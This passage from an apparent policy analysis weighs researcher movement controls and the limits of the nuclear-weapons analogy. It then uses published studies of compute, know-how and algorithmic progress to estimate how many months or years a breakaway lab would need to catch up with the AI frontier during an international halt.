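A separate objection to limits on movement is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. It allows exceptions for national security only if they are written into law and necessary. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A secret list that extends to researchers' children would be hard to defend under that standard. Supporters could answer that soldiers and intelligence officers accept limits on their movements, and that a few hundred people could do the same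 for a fixed period in return for pay. Such limits would be easier to justify if researchers agreed to them in advance, but most AI researchers took their jobs without that condition.

Controls can also fall unfairly on one nationality. The US Department of Justice set up the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin with suspicion. Prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, including one against a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rules that applied to everyone in a given job would avoid the worst of this unfairness, and would probably work better, since a breakaway lab could recruit people of any nationality.

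### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference from nuclear weapons is that training programs and model weights can be copied exactly, whereas two bombs built to the same drawings are never quite alike. MacKenzie describes designers judging whether a scratch on a component mattered. A founder who could carry the right files, or rebuild them with an AI agent's help, would avoid much of the trouble the British had with parts they knew only by sight.

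AI researchers can also see far more of what goes wrong than bomb designers could. A nuclear explosion destroys any instruments near it, and each test costs a great deal. Engineers log every step of a training run and can stop it, return to a checkpoint and try again. They can also learn on small models for a few thousand dollars, without the flash and tremor that reveal a nuclear test. A novice can therefore get much more practice at training models than at designing bombs.

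The industry surrounding frontier AI is larger than the one surrounding nuclear weapons, and most of it would survive a halt. MacKenzie worried that the nuclear power industry could keep some weapons skills alive. In AI, millions of programmers work with the same tools as the frontier labs, and companies would still want people who can adapt and run models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that technological leads collapse within months. Its evidence is the narrowing percentage gap between American and Chinese models' test scores, which is a poor measure of how long a lead lasts. But open models lag the frontier by roughly three to eight months, which supports the general claim.

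In other ways, a breakaway lab would have a harder task than the bomb builders. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had thousands of their own engineers and national budgets that could fund the work for years without any sales. A small country hosting a few dozen foreign researchers could not do that as easily. A basic bomb also counts as a success if it explodes at all, even well below its predicted yield. A lab trying to reach the old frontier has to match the best model on hundreds of tasks, and if it ends up a year behind, an open model that anyone can download may already be as good.

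## How know-how weighs against computing power, and how long a breakaway lab would take

How far a breakaway lab falls behind depends on its chips and on how well its staff use them. Each can partly make up for the other, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same capability.

### What 809 models suggest

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure the two influences separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" is their term for what one developer does better than others with the same compute. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, estimated its training compute as six operations per weight per token, and fitted this equation:

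ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side, the log-odds, is zero at a score of 50% and rises with the score.

| Term | What it captures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Scale | Ten times more compute takes a model from 50% to 69% |
| Period | Progress that the whole field shares | By late 2024, models scored as if they had 7.5 times the compute of early 2023 models |
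| Company | A developer's average advantage over small developers | From 2.3 times the compute (DeepSeek) to about 60 times (Microsoft) |
| Remainder | Everything else about one model | A 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer |

The formula 10^(effect ÷ 0.789) converts any effect into a multiple of compute. For example, the period effect of 0.692 is equivalent to about 7.5 times as much compute. The 41-fold spread compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, so it leaves out the most extreme cases.

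Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score and the company that built the model explains 14 to 18%, leaving nearly half unexplained. Compute matters far more among the best models. Llama 2 70B, the top early model, scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, the top late one, scored 84.6% with roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier.

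Methods matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold during the period, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute. But a breakaway lab would be aiming for a level that others had already reached, where Mertens and colleagues found that know-how plays a bigger role.

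### How far to trust the 80 to 90%

The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1, because the study does not count the compute that models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Evidence from GPT-5, a later model, also suggests a smaller role for training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap worth about a year of progress at the frontier.

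The compute figures for the largest models are also uncertain. Companies rarely publish them for closed models, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from one website, then repeated the analysis without them. The best model in the repeat is DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at 10^25.8 FLOP, more than 18 times Epoch AI's estimate. They seem to have counted all of V3's weights, although it uses only about one in 18 of them for each token. V3's log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's. (The study's table gives 2.5, which doesn't match the two models' scores.) Scale accounts for 1.5 of that difference if their compute figure is used, but would account for about 0.5 with Epoch AI's figure if nothing else in the equation changed.

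The company effect is a poor measure of what people could carry abroad, because it includes data and the use of stronger models as teachers as well as skill. Microsoft's large advantage probably comes mostly from its small Phi models, which it trained largely on artificial text. The effects for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff a breakaway lab would most want, are equivalent to about 10 and 9 times the compute. But the margins of error are so wide that neither effect is clearly different from zero.

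The study relies mainly on one test. On a second test, a set of competition mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was about 75%, and the spread within companies was 186-fold. The 809 models are also not fully independent, since 770 of them are versions of 211 base models.

For a breakaway lab, the equation's most important omission is experiment compute. The equation covers only the runs that produced released models, so a team that wasted $50 million on failed runs and released nothing doesn't appear. Also, if only skilled teams can use enormous amounts of compute without wasting it, some of the effect the equation attributes to compute comes from their skill.

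### Can know-how make up for a tenth of the compute?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete with them at the frontier. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the larger lab still has ten times as much effective compute.

A small lab has a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, because it has less to lose if they fail. But the leaders can test more ideas, and some ideas work better at larger scale. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with a lot of compute. Copying helps the leaders too. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other firms doing similar work raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%, which is far too little to make up for a tenfold gap.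 Training on stronger models' outputs helps most, but Epoch AI expects it to reduce the compute needed by only several-fold.

Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited, and there are good reasons to doubt the conclusion. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI unveiled o1 and roughly matched it with perhaps a tenth of the compute, although reasoning was an unusually large advance. Separate savings also multiply, so a threefold saving from copying and another threefold saving from distillation would come to ninefold if the two don't overlap.

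Know-how can also reduce the compute that a lab spends on trials. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Suppose a breakaway lab had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute but could spend half of it on final runs, because its founders remembered which ideas had failed. Its final runs would then use about 5% as much compute as all of OpenAI's research, so the tenfold gap in research compute would shrink to about a twofold gap in compute for final runs. If the lab spent 22.6% of its research compute on final runs, as MiniMax did, the gap would be about fourfold. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is known to have had many staff from the leading labs, so a breakaway lab should do better than they did, but how much better is unknown.

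Much research also needs few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s, and nine needed almost no computation. The requirements are growing, and if the trend continues, the typical new idea will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which a lab with a few thousand chips could still manage. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, not the earlier failures or the later tests at scale, which use much of the computing power.

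Epoch AI's argument also assumes a race. Under a halt, a new method would help only the breakaway lab.

### How fast the compute needed falls

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. The paper covered only pre-training, and most newer estimates are higher.

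Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from this equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a lab gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models of the same generation differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. That factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which generation's k is used. It is higher, about 9, when b is tracked among the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

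The equation also implies that better methods alone, with compute held constant, would raise capability by roughly 0.3 a year. The frontier has actually risen by 0.55 a year, so better methods would deliver a little over half of recent progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Its author, Aaron Scher, also led the work on the draft agreement. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he found the least compute that had been enough to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's index by each date, then measured how steeply that minimum fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average with weights that Scher chose himself was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the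 true figure is between 2 and 200.

For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the same tests.

Catching up is faster than leading because a follower can distil from stronger models and often knows roughly what worked. The leader has to find the method first, and may use far more compute than necessary because it doesn't yet know how much it needs.

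The 60-fold figure is less reliable than the 16-fold one. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that a few wasteful models distorted the result. When Scher removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell from 60-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic also said that newer models are better prepared for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. Yet when Scher asked for a forecast, the critic's central estimate for the next year was about 13-fold.

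All these rates come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and some methods work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small transformers with the LSTM, the older design they replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but a 29th to reach a lower one. Most changes to the transformer since 2017 gave the same small saving at every size. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been much slower for those with little compute. If they are right, a breakaway lab with a fixed stock of chips could progress more slowly than these rates. But their largest model had only 29 million weights, and their conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend roughly 100,000-fold in compute.

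Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, reviews this evidence and estimates a rate of about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. It also attributes much of the progress to better data, which labs can improve without a larger cluster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

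| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, converted by Epoch AI | Mostly changes in model design, for runs of 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | Not given |
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Amodei | An informal guess | 4-fold | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
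| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200 |

### A lab thirty times short

We can use these rates to estimate how far behind a breakaway lab would be in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. If the lab has a tenth of the leaders' compute and gets a third as much from each operation, its effective compute is 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 of theirs. The tenth is roughly how a lab with 10,000 chips would have compared with xAI's first data centre, which had 100,000, and the third is a guess.

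If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency threefold, their effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose that the lab somehow grows just as fast. It stays 30 times short, and its models match the ones that the leaders had some time earlier:

lag = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln 30 ÷ ln 15 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months

The growth rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at fivefold for the largest models' compute and two- to sixfold for efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold growth in compute by 3-fold in pre-training efficiency and 3-fold in post-training, for a total of more than 30-fold. The table shows the lag for several combinations.

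| Yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute | Lab 10 times short | Lab 30 times short | Lab 100 times short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (5 × 2) | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 15-fold (5 × 3) | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 30-fold (5 × 6) | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50-fold (5 × 10) | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |

Faster growth shortens the lag because the leaders passed the lab's level more recently. The model fits the record of Chinese companies reasonably well. They have had roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute and trailed by seven months on average, which is near the bottom of the first column.

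A breakaway lab that relied on smuggled chips could hardly increase its compute fivefold every year. If its chips stayed fixed while its efficiency tripled each year, its shortfall would grow from 30-fold to 150-fold after one year and 750-fold after two. Its lag would grow from 15 months to 22 and then 29.

### When the frontier stops

Under a halt, the lab's shortfall would shrink even if its chips stayed fixed, because its methods would improve while the leaders' best model stayed the same. The time it needs is:

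time = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

A lab that gains threefold each year needs about 3.1 years (ln 30 ÷ ln 3) to close a 30-fold gap. At MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year, it needs about 1.2 years.

| The lab's yearly gain in efficiency | 10 times short | 30 times short | 100 times short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
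| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |

The 6-fold row also fits a lab that improves its methods threefold and doubles its chips each year. A lab with a fixed budget would gain less, because computing per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

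The lower rates probably fit an isolated lab better, because a whole competing field produced MIRI's 16-fold rate. A breakaway lab could make up its threefold disadvantage in methods fairly quickly, because its founders once worked with the better methods. To make up for the remaining tenfold shortage of compute, it would have to invent methods that the leaders never had. If it closed the threefold gap in one year and then improved only twofold a year, it would need about 4.3 years in total.

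A halt also lets the lab make up for missing chips with time. If the best model took three months to train, a lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the chips could train the same model in 30 months without inventing anything. A lab with a thirtieth of the chips, whose methods became three times as efficient each year, would finish soonest by improving them for about 23 months and then training for 11. That would take 34 months, compared with 40 if it waited until it could train the model in three months. Few teams would want to commit all their chips to one run for that long, but a lab with no competitors to overtake it could take the risk.

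In this model, a tenfold shortage of compute always delays a lab about twice as long as a threefold shortage of know-how, because ln 10 is about twice ln 3. If the yearly gain is threefold, the delays are 2.1 years and 1 year. But the know-how gap may be much wider than threefold, since Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 60-fold between companies.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

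The model's timeline starts when the lab has a working team and cluster. Recruiting people, moving them abroad and getting chips could easily take a year before that. xAI released its first AI model about eight months after its founding and Thinking Machines took 17 months, but both could buy or rent chips openly.

It also assumes that every run succeeds. A three-month run that fails in its last week sets the lab back three months, plus the time needed to find out why it failed. A lab with a small cluster can't run a second attempt alongside the first.

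The equation's most serious omission is a minimum number of experts. It treats know-how as a smooth multiplier, so halving know-how only doubles the compute needed. But a lab where nobody can tell a harmless loss spike from a ruined run may produce no useful model, however many chips it has. This reference's staffing estimate puts the minimum at about 13 experienced people, or six if AI agents can cover the other functions. DeepSeek's record suggests that a lab can also train its own experts in a year or two.

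The next table adds allowances for setup and failed runs, which are rough guesses. In the strongest case, the lab starts from an open model three months behind the frontier. At 15-fold yearly growth, that leaves it short by a factor of only about 2. In the weakest case, it has about 3,000 chips compared with 100,000 and a third of the efficiency, so it is short by a factor of about 100.

| | Starts from an open model | 30 times short | 100 times short |
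|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering people and chips | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Improving methods and training, at a 3-fold yearly gain | 10 months | 34 months | 47 months |
| Failed runs | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **16 months** | **About 4 years** | **About 6 years** |
| Total at a 16-fold yearly gain | 12 months | Under 3 years | About 4 years |

The first column is consistent with Mistral and xAI, which took 15 to 17 months to match the best model that existed when they started. That column optimistically assumes that the lab could improve the open model as easily as its original developer could. The last column's assumption that an isolated lab could keep tripling its efficiency for three years is also optimistic, so six years may be too short.

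Members of an agreement could lengthen these times by restricting either chips or people. At a threefold yearly gain, cutting the lab's chips to a tenth would add about two years, whatever its starting point. Keeping half of its experts away might add only a few months if the lab still had more than the minimum number it needed, but could stop it altogether if it didn't.
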